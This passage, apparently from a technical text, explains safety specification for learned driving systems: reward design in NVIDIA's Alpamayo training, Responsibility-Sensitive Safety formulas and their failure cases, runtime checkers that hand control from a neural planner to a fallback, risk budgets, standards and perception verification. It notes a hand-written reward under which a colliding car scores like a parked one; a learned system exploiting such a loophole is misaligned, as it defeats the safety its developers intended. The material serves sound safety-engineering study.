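| With explanation reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With matching reward added | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With safety reward added | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding good explanations alone produced better explanations that fitted the driving less well. Close encounters fell most when NVIDIA penalised unsafe paths directly.

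NVIDIA also tested the model's driving in simulations of 75 difficult 20-second scenes, in which other road users repeated their recorded movements. The model left the road in 11% of scenes, compared with 17% for a model trained without explanations. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, a difference well within the margin of error.

Training in simulation, where the model's driving affects what happens next, has since become more important. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that this training improved the simulated driving of Alpamayo 2 Edge, a version small enough to run in a car, by 48.9%. The developers also used AlpaJudge, a model calibrated to human judgements, to reward good explanations.

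Developers who train a driving model in simulation often write the reward by hand. In its guide to AlpaGym, its software for this training, NVIDIA suggests a simple first version with +1 for progress, −10 for a collision, −5 for leaving the road, and a small penalty for distance from the recorded drive. If a completed 20-second scene earns 1 point for progress, a car that collides about once every 200 seconds scores the same as one that stays parked. RoaD avoids such a reward by using the model's own simulated drives as new demonstrations, and reports 54% fewer collisions in simulation.

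### What an auditor can inspect

An auditor who finds no written objective can still ask for the documents used in its place: the rules for selecting recordings, the instructions to raters, the source of the preference pairs, and any reward used in simulation. Developers don't always release them. Anyone can download the Alpamayo models and test how they drive, but NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) confirms that the training recordings are private, including the 115,000 hours behind the newest large model, Alpamayo 2 Super. Outsiders therefore can't check whose driving that model copied. KE:SAI, by contrast, trained only on public data and published its code and a log of more than 50 experiments, including the failures.

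The model's explanations are less useful than they look. Even after all the training listed in the table, the matching score was 0.83, so about one explanation in six either contradicted the path or was too unclear for the check to interpret. An explanation that matches the path may still not describe what caused the network to produce that path.

Changing one thing at a time in a scene gives better evidence. Bansal and colleagues ran their network through 20 simulated scenes with and without stop signs, and 20 with and without other vehicles, and it responded correctly each time. An auditor could do the same with the van scene by moving the cyclist, replacing the solid line with a broken one, or changing how long the van has been there. Repeating the scene with longer and longer waits would show when the car starts to cross the line, and so how many seconds of delay outweigh a line violation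 in the network's choices. That figure would apply only to streets like the simulated one, and the auditor would have to measure it again after each retraining.

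## Setting a hard limit on the car's manoeuvres

A limit that developers enforce outside the network stays the same even if retraining changes how the network drives. The best-known limit of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances and for what a car must do when a distance stops being safe. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) at Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

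RSS aims for a car that never causes a crash. It doesn't require that the car never be in one, because a car in the middle lane of a full motorway can't stop its neighbours from driving into it, and it could avoid that position only by staying off the road. RSS puts five common-sense rules into mathematical form: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where you can't see, and avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

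### How far to stay behind the car in front

Suppose a self-driving car is following another car, whose driver suddenly brakes. The rear car is travelling at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. Four more numbers describe the worst case:

- ρ is the rear car's response time, before it starts to brake.
- a is the most it might accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least braking it will then apply.
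- b_max is the hardest the front car will brake.

During the response time, the rear car covers at most v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² and reaches a speed of at most v_r + ρ·a. It then needs up to (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) to stop. The front car travels at least v_f²/(2·b_max) before it stops. The gap at the start has to cover the difference:

d = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)).

The maximum of zero and the rest of the formula is used because the rest can be negative when the front car is much faster, and then any gap is enough.

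With both cars at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared,

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres,

or about two seconds of driving. Tyres, weather and slope all affect the result through the two braking figures.

| Situation | b_min | b_max | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4 | 8 | 40.4 m |
| Rear car guarantees stronger braking | 6 | 8 | 22.0 m |
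| Front car has better brakes | 4 | 10 | 45.4 m |
| Both cars on a 10% downhill slope | 3 | 7 | 55 m |
| Both cars on snow | 2 | 2 | 20.5 m |
| Only the rear car on snow | 2 | 8 | 95.5 m |

On evenly snowy roads the gap between two cars can be quite short, because the front car can't stop quickly either. A short gap becomes dangerous when the front car has more grip than the one behind. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) describes a front car that brakes on a cleared wheel track while the car behind, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice. A car following at 20 metres would then need a gap of more than 80 metres.

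Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose these numbers. Assuming a very high b_max is almost always safe, but it treats every car ahead as stationary, which would make normal traffic impossible. They want regulators to set the values and accept that the values may differ for wet or icy roads.

### From one safe gap to no collisions

When a gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must start braking within the response time, at b_min or harder, and keep braking until the gap is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. The RSS term for this is "proper response".

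The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions divides the drive into stretches, each starting with a safe gap. The cars can't collide while the gap stays safe, because they would have to get too close first. If the gap shrinks to d, the car begins the proper response, and d is by definition large enough for the car to complete that response without contact. The response ends either with a safe gap or with the car stopped until the gap is safe again. The next stretch then begins, and the same reasoning applies to it and to every later one.

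RSS defines a safe sideways distance in much the same way. Two cars are in danger only when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. A car drifting towards its neighbour has to stop drifting, while a car closing in from behind has to brake. At junctions the response also depends on who has priority, but a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction.

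The argument extends to a whole street because RSS treats road users in pairs. The car calculates its response to each neighbour and follows the tightest restriction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the definitions so that these restrictions never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another. If all road users follow the rules, every pair stays apart and no collisions can occur. The proof depends on several assumptions, and Koopman and colleagues give examples of ways that many of them can fail.

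| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The front car brakes no harder than b_max and doesn't roll backwards | It hits a fallen boulder, or slides back down an icy hill |
| The rear car responds in time and brakes at b_min or harder | Its brakes overheat, or a puddle soaks them |
| Grip doesn't change during the manoeuvre | The road ices over, or a lorry spills its load |
| The measured positions, speeds and lanes are correct | A sensor misses a vehicle, or places it in the wrong lane |
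| Hidden road users move at reasonable speeds | A child runs out from behind a parked car |
| All other road users follow the rules | A driver cuts in, or a pedestrian crosses on red |

On a single-lane road, a car that follows RSS won't hit the car in front, even if the other driver doesn't follow RSS, as long as that driver brakes no harder than b_max and doesn't reverse. RSS can rule out every collision only if everyone follows it.

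Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the original derivation leaves out. The derivation assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear car is guaranteed to, so that the two are closest either at the start or after both have stopped. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared comes up behind a lorry travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at only 4 metres per second squared. Ignoring the response time, the car needs 56.25 metres to stop and the lorry needs 50, so the formula gives a safe gap of 6.25 metres. But the car remains faster than the lorry for 2.5 seconds and gains 12.5 metres on it in that time. With a gap of 6.25 metres, it would hit the lorry in under a second. The corrected formula also checks the gap at the moment when the two speeds are equal.

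### Checking a learned planner

The RSS test uses only present positions and speeds. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method's logic, explains that the test replaces a question about the future with a condition a computer can check immediately. A small program can therefore supervise a neural network without access to its inner workings.

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which the learned planner drives while the car meets the safe-distance condition. When the condition fails, a switch hands control to a simple program that carries out the proper response. The planner gets control back only once there is a clear margin, so that the two don't alternate several times a second.

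In the double-parked van example, such a checker would prevent some crashes but wouldn't make the car drive well. Suppose the self-driving car pulls out at 5 metres per second towards a car approaching at 12. RSS calculates the distance that two cars meeting head-on in one lane need to stop. That distance is about 42 metres, given the earlier response time and acceleration, and braking of 4 metres per second squared for the self-driving car and 3 for the oncoming car, which is in its own lane. If the oncoming car is 80 metres away, the checker allows the self-driving car to pull out. About two seconds later the gap is down to 42 metres, and both cars have to brake to a halt, facing each other beside the van. The checker would also never intervene if the planner kept the car waiting behind the van indefinitely.

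Guan and colleagues expect practical end-to-end systems to need a layer of this kind, because published work on such systems offers better benchmark results but few formal guarantees. RSS is one of several options. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes monitors that compare the planned path with the predicted movements of other road users and switch to a fallback controller if the two conflict. Unlike RSS, which uses worst-case limits, these monitors depend on predictions.

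All these checks work on distances and speeds, so they can miss other kinds of error. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) points out that they are not designed to detect when a model gets a direction wrong or reports something that isn't in the scene. For example, a car that turns left when its route goes right can still keep a safe distance from everyone.

### Manheim's proposal for a bounded risk

In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, David Manheim proposes combining RSS with other guarantees to limit the risk from the whole car. Manheim offers this as a counterexample to the view that mathematical proofs about AI are useless in the physical world.

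The lowest layer is a small operating-system kernel, the core program on which all the others run. Engineers can already prove that such a kernel is free of certain faults, including deadlocks, and that its tasks finish within a known time. That time limit matters for RSS because the response time ρ includes the time the computer takes. A simple, proven program runs on top of the kernel and lets the learned driver carry out only manoeuvres that RSS allows. The design also relies on a measured failure rate for the sensors, which engineers can lower by adding backups.

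If the code is proven correct and the sensor data are accurate, the car does only what RSS permits. The chance that it causes a crash is then no greater than the chance that the sensors or other hardware fail. A later section examines this inference. Manheim claims only that the surrounding code confines the learned driver, not that the driver becomes safe.

The essay originally stated that if all cars followed the rules, they would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong. A commenter called such claims obvious falsehoods and said that RSS was nowhere close to a formalisation of safe driving. Manheim then added exceptions for pedestrians who step out suddenly where there is no crossing, for other illegal acts, and for events such as lightning strikes. He also narrowed the claim to say that the cars would "cause" accidents, rather than "have" them, only when their sensors were wrong.

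These changes make the claim much easier to defend, but also much narrower. The commenter's other examples are harder to answer. The sensors might all be accurate while the software misunderstands the layout of the road, or an obstruction might force cars to leave the marked road for a few metres. Neither a proven kernel nor a low rate of sensor failure helps in these cases. The argument would also have to show how often the software interprets the road correctly. For a learned component, that is much harder to establish than the failure rate of a radar unit. Manheim mentions research on applying formal methods to perception, but the essay gives no figure for how often the interpretation is correct.

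A gate around the network that is strict enough for a proof may leave the car hardly able to drive, but if the gate is loosened enough for good driving, nobody may be able to prove that everything it lets through is safe. RSS seems to avoid this problem when the car is following another, since a gap of 22 or 40 metres is workable on most roads. It is much less clear that RSS can avoid it at a crowded junction with pedestrians, roadworks and a bus pulling out.

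### When the measurements are wrong

Koopman and colleagues wrote their critique as part of a project to test and improve RSS, with funding from Intel, which then owned Mobileye. They object to relying on exact measurements because any sensor has some chance, however small, of producing a run of bad readings. A car can't collect more readings until that chance is negligible, because it may have to brake within a fraction of a second.

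Small measurement errors matter too. If the radar reads 21 metres per second when the car in front is doing 20, the calculated safe gap in the first example is 2.6 metres too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a more serious case, in which a car travelling at 30 metres per second approaches a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. An error of 5 metres in the vehicle's position, less than 3.5% of the distance, can place it at the roadside when it is actually in the car's lane. The car then doesn't slow down, although it should already be braking at 3 metres per second squared. To address this, they measure positions relative to the lanes and use independent sensor systems. RSS doesn't specify how often perception may fail, which is a separate requirement.

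### One set of limits for every road

Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe gap at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) for different combinations of brakes and road surfaces. The gap ranged from 1.4 metres to 727 metres, with the largest figure for a rear car on ice behind one with excellent grip. On good roads, with strong brakes on both cars, it was about 40 metres. If a developer sets one limit for every condition, the car will therefore either be unsafe on ice or keep gaps too long to be practical in summer.

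They recommend dividing the operating conditions into many small regions, such as "flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 miles per hour" or "hill with patches of ice", and proving safety separately within each. The uncertainty then becomes the chance that the car has selected the wrong region. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) takes a similar approach, proving safety within a chosen set of scenarios, and acknowledges that choosing the set is hard because real scenes vary so much.

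Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, tested a version that adapts automatically. Every two seconds, a vision-language model uses a camera image to label the road as dry, wet or snowy, and to label the weather and the light. The software converts these labels into an assumed level of grip and an extra following distance for poor visibility.

In one simulated test, a car on a snowy road had to react when the car in front braked hard to a stop. The test car failed in 9 of 18 runs when the assumptions were fixed at dry-road values, but succeeded in all 18 when they were adapted. In the failed runs, it braked and steered harder than the snow allowed and slid out of its lane. None of the failures was a rear-end crash, and the gap to the car in front was usually large enough.

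The original following formula does not account for steering, which uses the same grip as braking. The two together are limited by

√(braking² + cornering²) ≤ μg,

where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. On snow with μ = 0.2, the limit is 1.96 metres per second squared. A car rounding a bend with a radius of 100 metres at 50 km/h uses 1.93 of that for cornering. What remains for braking is less than 0.4, while on a straight road the full 1.96 would be available. Yang and colleagues include this shared limit in their version, and the adapted car slowed down before bends.

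However, the new limit, and with it the formal guarantee, now depends on a neural network labelling the road surface correctly from a photograph. The network misclassified the surface in 6 of 1,056 test images, all from the simulator it was trained on, and nobody has yet tested the method on real roads. At one image every two seconds, that rate would mean an error about every six minutes. Most such errors would probably be brief and harmless, but labelling snow as "dry" would restore the assumptions that failed in half the runs.

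### Too much caution

Even on a dry road, RSS can keep a car further back than most people would drive. *ScenePilot* (2026) explains that the formula can overestimate the distance needed to avoid a collision, because it assumes that the car behind takes a full response time to react, possibly accelerating during that time, and then brakes weakly. In dense traffic, other drivers are likely to move into a 40-metre gap. The car then has to drop back again, which slows everyone behind it.

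RSS is designed to limit this. It lets a car merge even if the driver behind then has to slow down, as long as that driver has enough room to respond. A self-driving car with quick reactions and dependable brakes can also justify a higher b_min, which nearly halved the gap in the first example.

Mobileye argues that the remaining choice belongs to regulators. On a residential street with parked cars on both sides, the safest system would creep along in case a child on an electric bike shot out, and block traffic. Society already accepts some risk there, and Mobileye wants regulation to define how much. This is reasonable, although it also suits Mobileye, which would prefer to have the values settled before its cars crash. RSS therefore leaves the conflict between safety and progress to be resolved by whoever chooses the parameters.

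Koopman and colleagues suggest adjusting the car's caution to what it can observe. The risk of a child running out is low in the middle of the night and higher when children are nearby. If a ball rolls into the street, the car should assume that a child will follow, and slow right down. Human drivers do much the same, but a developer would have to supply the car with probabilities, which can be wrong.

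The same trade-off appears when software runs partly outside the car. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) used RSS to decide when a car should stop relying on remote computers for driving functions. The scenarios became significantly safer as measured by the RSS rules, but the car used the remote service less. This result doesn't show that the method would prevent more injuries.

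### Agreeing on what others might do

Different safety models need many of the same assumptions, such as how hard another driver might brake. In April 2022, the engineering association IEEE published a standard for these assumptions, IEEE 2846-2022. It lists the minimum assumptions that developers must consider about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour in a set of common scenarios. It doesn't require developers to use RSS. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, describes ways to choose and check values for the assumptions. An amendment to IEEE 2846-2022 has also been approved.

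The standard makes it easier for a regulator to ask two companies the same questions, but it does not certify a car. IEEE's working group excludes perception and prediction errors from the standard's scope and notes that the standard "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios". A company could consider every listed assumption and still choose a value for b_max that a heavily modified sports car would exceed.

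### Which harms the limit covers

RSS holds a road user responsible for a crash if they failed to make the proper response. If a pedestrian is waiting at a red light while a car approaches on green, the car may drive at normal speed on the assumption that she will stay on the pavement. If she steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible. A careful driver who noticed that she was drunk and swaying would already have slowed down, but the rule about priority doesn't require it.

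Some crashes leave no one clearly to blame. Suppose a self-driving car follows another at a safe distance, and the front car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The self-driving car was entitled to assume that the driver ahead would keep a safe distance from any obstacle. If it can't swerve too, it may hit the stationary vehicle without having broken a rule, while the driver who did break one avoids the crash.

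RSS can also assign blame to a vehicle that departs from its proper response in a way that helps other road users, as *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) notes. For example, a car might brake more gently than RSS requires because a lorry is skidding towards it from behind. The car would be breaking its rule even if this prevented a crash.

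A proof of RSS therefore supports a limit on how often a car causes certain collisions, if the measurements are correct and the tyres grip as assumed. This is close to what the draft UN technical regulation requires, and it is useful because rear-end crashes and reckless cut-ins injure people. The proof sets no limit on how many people are hurt in crashes that others cause, or on the harm done by delays.

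## Dividing the whole requirement among the parts

RSS protects a car only if the sensors measure distances correctly and the brakes slow the car as quickly as the formula assumes. Different teams, and often different companies, build the sensors, the planner and the brakes. None of them can design a part from the instruction "never cause a crash", so someone has to translate it into a requirement for each part.

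### Hazards, fault trees and budgets

The translation usually starts with a hazard analysis, as required by ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electronics and software. Engineers list the ways a function could fail and the situations in which each failure could hurt someone. They score each combination on how severe the injuries would be (up to 3), how often the situation arises (up to 4), and how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid the harm (up to 3). A total of 10 gives the strictest safety level, D. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality control. The level determines how rigorously engineers must analyse, design and verify the system, as Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*.

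Suppose the electronics stop passing on the software's brake commands while a cyclist is just ahead. The severity is 3, and the situation is common enough to rate a 4. A human driver could still press the pedal, so the third rating might be 2, for a total of 9. In a car without a driver, that rating would probably be 3, which would raise the total to 10 and move the electronics from level C to level D.

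Engineers can then draw a fault tree. At the top they put a harm, such as hitting the oncoming car while passing the double-parked van, and they work down through the events that could cause it. Where any one of several events is enough, their probabilities roughly add. Where two independent events must both happen, their probabilities multiply. If a camera and a lidar each independently miss an oncoming car once in 10,000 encounters, both miss it once in 100 million. But if thick spray blinds both sensors in one encounter in a million, both miss the car at least a hundred times as often.

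A risk budget starts from a tolerable total and gives each branch of the tree a share. Take a limit of one fatal crash in 500 million kilometres. At an average of 50 km/h, that is one in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. A team might divide it like this:

| Cause | Fatal crashes allowed per hour |
|---|---|
| Faults in hardware or software | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Perception overlooks or misplaces a road user | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
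| Prediction or planning leads to an unsafe path | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Causes nobody has listed | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |

If the car has five encounters an hour in which overlooking someone would be fatal, perception can overlook at most one road user in 100 million. The shares are a matter of judgement, because a better lidar may be cheaper than a better planner. The share in the last row can only be a guess.

ISO 26262 lets engineers divide safety levels in a similar way. For example, two independent subsystems can share a level D goal, with each built to level B. Kirchner and colleagues propose applying this idea inside a neural network by giving each kind of sensor its own input branch, so that the car can keep driving if the camera fails. But the branches all feed one shared network, so an error there would affect every branch. The proposal is a concept without test results, and it leaves the question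 of how to verify the branches' independence to future work.

### Harm without a fault

ISO 26262 offers little help with the perception row of the budget. Its numerical targets, such as fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour for level D, apply to random hardware failures. For software, it prescribes development methods instead. A network may mistake a pedestrian for a road sign even when its hardware is working and it is running as its developers built it.

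A second standard, ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken. The function may perform too poorly for the situation, or its specification may have omitted the situation.

| | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | A fault in electronics or software | Insufficient performance or specification, or foreseeable misuse |
| Example at the van | A camera cable works loose | Low sun hides the oncoming car from a working camera |
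| What developers must do | Rate hazards, set safety goals, and build to the required level | Find the conditions that trigger hazards, then improve the function or restrict its use |
| What they must show | That faults are rare enough, or that the car handles them safely | That the remaining risk is acceptable in known situations and, as far as testing can show, in unknown ones |

ISO 21448 calls for developers to set acceptance criteria before they test, but it doesn't specify how often a network may fail to detect a pedestrian. Developers have to derive that figure from their own risk budget.

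### Contracts between parts

A budget limits how often a part may fail, but it doesn't define what counts as a failure. Engineers can define that with an assume-guarantee contract, which specifies how a part must behave as long as its inputs and surroundings meet stated assumptions.

In the first stopping-distance example, the car travels at 30 km/h with a half-second delay and needs just under 10 metres to stop. Three contracts could divide the work of stopping it before any stationary obstacle.

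| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Daylight, clean lenses, nothing blocking the view | Reports every obstacle within 11 m, accurate to 1 m, in 0.2 s |
| Planner | Perception's guarantee | Orders full braking within 0.1 s once the reported distance is 11 m or less |
| Brakes | A dry road | Reach 6 m/s² within 0.2 s of the order |

An obstacle reported at 11 metres may be only 10 metres away, which is still just enough. The contracts also show what happens when a supplier falls short. If the brakes need 0.4 seconds, the car travels another 1.7 metres before it slows, so perception has to report obstacles when they are that much farther away.

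Engineers can test the brake contract on a track and check the planner's by analysing its code. The perception contract is harder to check because "every obstacle" has no definition that anyone could compare with a camera image. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) splits the requirement not to run over pedestrians into detecting all pedestrians and avoiding all those detected. Proving that the car detects all pedestrians would require a description of every possible image containing one, in any weather and from any camera angle. Anyone who had such a description could use it to find pedestrians without error, and so would already have solved the perception problem.

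One proposal uses a simulator to define the requirement. The simulator's settings list where each pedestrian stands, so the requirement becomes "for every possible setting, the network finds the pedestrians that the setting placed in the image". A proof of this covers images that no test generated, but it covers pedestrians only as the simulator draws them. The demonstration of the method used a toy example.

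In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016, revised 2017 and 2020), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry argue that engineers can prove something about a large system from its parts only if they can specify those parts, which may be impossible for perception. In the 2020 revision, they add that a theory of assume-guarantee contracts for AI-based systems did not yet exist. Researchers have since written contracts for particular perception networks. But Watson, Alur and colleagues note in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) that such a contract gives no measure of the system's safety when the network fails to meet it.

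### Why detection accuracy is a poor requirement

Developers lack a definition of a pedestrian, so they commonly use labelled images instead and require the network to agree with the labels. For example, they might allow it to miss a pedestrian in at most 1% of video frames. Suppose the network processes ten frames a second, and the car brakes too late if the network misses a pedestrian ten frames in a row.

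The budget allowed perception to overlook one road user in 100 million, or 10⁻⁸. If the network misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is a trillion times lower than the budget allows. If the misses are fully correlated, so that the network sees a given pedestrian in either all ten frames or none, the chance is 0.01, which is a million times higher than the budget allows.

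Real misses probably fall between these extremes, since consecutive frames show the same person in the same coat and the same light. But even a little correlation greatly raises the chance of ten misses in a row. Suppose the network fails to detect one pedestrian in 1,000 in every frame, perhaps because they are carrying something large, and its other misses are independent. The chance of ten misses in a row is then almost exactly one in 1,000. To meet the budget, the group it always misses would have to be smaller than one pedestrian in 100 million, which is far too few to noticeably change the 1% figure.

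Accuracy also counts every error equally, although a car can safely misread a distant vehicle that is driving away but not one that has stopped just ahead. In a 2021 talk, *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, Seshia showed two mistakes by the same image network in a simulated emergency-braking system, only one of which was hazardous.

False alarms make the requirement harder still. If the network wrongly reports an obstacle in 1% of frames, a car that brakes at every report will brake about once every ten seconds. The planner could wait for three reports in a row before braking, but that would add two frames, or 0.2 seconds, to the delay, which is all the time the contract allows for the brakes. The accuracy required of perception therefore depends on how the planner uses its reports and how fast the car is going.

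### The case for specifying the whole vehicle instead

Seshia and colleagues conclude that engineers should start at the other end. In the 2017 revision, they argue that formally specifying a learned component "may be unnecessary", and that in many if not most cases it is easier to specify the whole system. Their example is a car that must keep a minimum distance from any object while it is moving. In the temporal logic introduced earlier, where □ means "always", the rule is

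□ (moving → distance to every object > Δ),

where Δ is the minimum distance. The rule mentions no images, labels or networks.

This is a good argument against the view that the whole is always harder to specify. In a simulator, a program can check the distance exactly because the simulator records every object's position. The rule still applies if the developers replace the network, and it identifies the perception errors that matter, which are the ones that bring the car too close to something. Seshia and colleagues accept that testing the network may still require some specification of it, but they think an approximate one, inferred from its behaviour, could be enough.

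The rule is easy to state partly because it leaves out most of what people want from a car. A car can satisfy it by staying parked or by waiting behind the van until the van leaves. It can also run a red light at an empty junction, or brake so hard at every shadow that its passengers are hurt, without breaking the rule.

Choosing Δ also brings back much of the earlier difficulty. If Δ is 30 centimetres, the car may overtake a cyclist with only 40 centimetres to spare. Raising it to 1.5 metres prevents this, but also forbids the car from passing the van with a metre to spare and from using many narrow streets. Developers could set a different distance for each kind of object, but on a real road the car would then have to know which objects are cyclists. The rule must also limit what counts as "any object", or it would forbid the car from driving past a falling leaf. And if a motorcyclist squeezes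 past the moving car, the car breaks the rule through no fault of its own, the kind of case RSS was designed to handle.

Each repair makes the rule longer and raises the questions about weights and priorities from earlier sections. Seshia and colleagues don't present the distance rule as a complete specification, and the later talk recommends combining strict rules with numerical goals, for example through rulebooks. But they compare perception, one of the hardest parts to specify, with avoiding collisions, one of the easiest requirements on the whole car. A braking requirement such as "reach 6 metres per second squared within 0.2 seconds" is easier to write than either, and easier than defining what it means to drive well. So whether the whole is easier to specify than a part depends on which requirement and which part are compared.

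The distance rule is also harder to check on a road than in a simulator. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian, its records will show no pedestrian and therefore no violation. Someone has to measure the distance by other means.

### Judging perception by what the vehicle does

Even an incomplete rule for the whole vehicle can expose faults in a part. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a software toolkit that searches a simulator for conditions in which a system breaks a stated rule. In one test, a simulated car had to steer around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car began to change lanes when they were less than 15 metres away. The rule required it to keep a minimum distance from the cones and not to swing too far across.

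The toolkit varied the positions of the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. When the vehicle behind the cones was orange, the network failed to detect the cones, and the car then changed lanes too late and crashed. The toolkit found this fault without anyone having to define a traffic cone, and few engineers would have thought to list orange vehicles as a hazard.

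The same search can help set a requirement for a part. In a second test, the team recreated a 2017 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which a driver turning left hit a self-driving car hidden by stopped traffic. They gave the simulated car a warning from equipment at the junction and varied the starting positions. This let them determine how much notice the car needed to avoid the crash reliably. The equipment's makers could then build to that requirement.

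A larger trial used TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a wing camera, and a hand-written controller steers. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) started the simulated aircraft up to 8 metres from the centreline. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the line within 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. It did so in 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

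To find out which part caused the failures, they replaced the network's estimates with the true position and repeated the failed runs. The aircraft now succeeded every time, so all the failures came from the network. It did badly in early morning light, at runway crossings, and on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture. The team confirmed the shadow's effect by switching off shadows in the simulator, which removed the afternoon fluctuations.

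Retraining on more varied images raised the success rate to 82%, and also emphasizing the runway crossing and the start of the runway raised it to 86%. The 86% network did better than the 82% network at the crossing but worse along the rest of the runway. When the team instead gave the 82% network extra training with more pictures of the crossing, its success rate fell to 73%. Improving a part where it is known to be weak can apparently make the whole system worse. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is too high for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet is a prototype not meant for use.

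### Calculating the effect of perception errors

Searching for failures doesn't show how likely they are. To calculate this, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, use a confusion matrix, a table of how often a network gives each label to each kind of object. In their example, a car approaches a pavement where there may be a pedestrian, another object or nothing. It must stop just before that point if there is a pedestrian, and otherwise keep going. Of every 15 pedestrians, the network labels 10 correctly, 2 as another object and 3 as empty pavement.

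At each step, the car gets a new label. It slows by one unit of speed if the label is "object", speeds up by one unit if it is "empty", and follows a plan for stopping at the right place if it is "pedestrian". The matrix therefore gives the probability of every change of speed, and standard software can calculate the chance that the car follows the rule for the whole drive.

One case is simple enough to work out by hand. A car that starts at speed 10 has just enough room to stop if it slows down at every step. For the first nine steps, either "pedestrian" or "object" will do, with a combined probability of 12/15. At the last step, only "pedestrian" will do. The chance of stopping is

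(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.09,

although the paper prints 0.895 through a slip of the decimal point. So a network that is right two-thirds of the time stops this car only 9% of the time. The same network does best with a car limited to speed 1, which can stop in a single step.

Badithela and colleagues also varied the balance between missed pedestrians and false alarms, but no setting satisfied every requirement. A network that missed fewer pedestrians made the car more likely to stop for them, but also more likely to stop when nobody was there.

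The calculation assumes that errors in successive steps are independent. In the earlier example of ten misses in a row, that assumption made the car look far safer than it might be. Here it makes the car look less safe than it might be. If the network gave the same label at every step, the car would stop whenever that label was "pedestrian", or 67% of the time. Engineers therefore can't tell whether assuming independence overstates or understates safety until they know how the planner uses the labels.

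Watson and colleagues accounted for one source of correlation, the lighting. TaxiNet estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They made a separate confusion matrix for each lighting condition and calculated the chance of a serious error, meaning that the aircraft was more than 8 metres from the centreline or its heading was more than 35 degrees off. Each stretch of taxiing lasted 20 steps, and the aircraft was at least 90% likely to start near the centreline and pointing roughly straight ahead.

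| Light in the first and second stretch | Highest chance of a serious error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Bright and dark images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled calculation treats the light as if it could change at random at every step. Its result is about ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one.

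For each stretch, the method records the chance of an error from every starting position and the chance of finishing in each possible position. To find the risk over two stretches, it multiplies the chance of getting through the first to each position by the risk from there in the second, adds up the results, and then adds the risk in the first. Once a computer has analysed each kind of stretch, which took about 80 seconds for TaxiNet, it can combine them in any order almost instantly.

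If nobody knows the order in advance, a looser limit still holds. Suppose that from a set of acceptable starting conditions the risk in any one stretch is at most ε, and that an aircraft that gets through a stretch always ends within the same set. Then the risk over k stretches is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For TaxiNet in constant bright light, ε can be 1%, so the limit over ten stretches is 9.6%. If the light may be bright or dark in any order, the smallest reported ε is 30.6%, and the limit over ten stretches rises to 97%.

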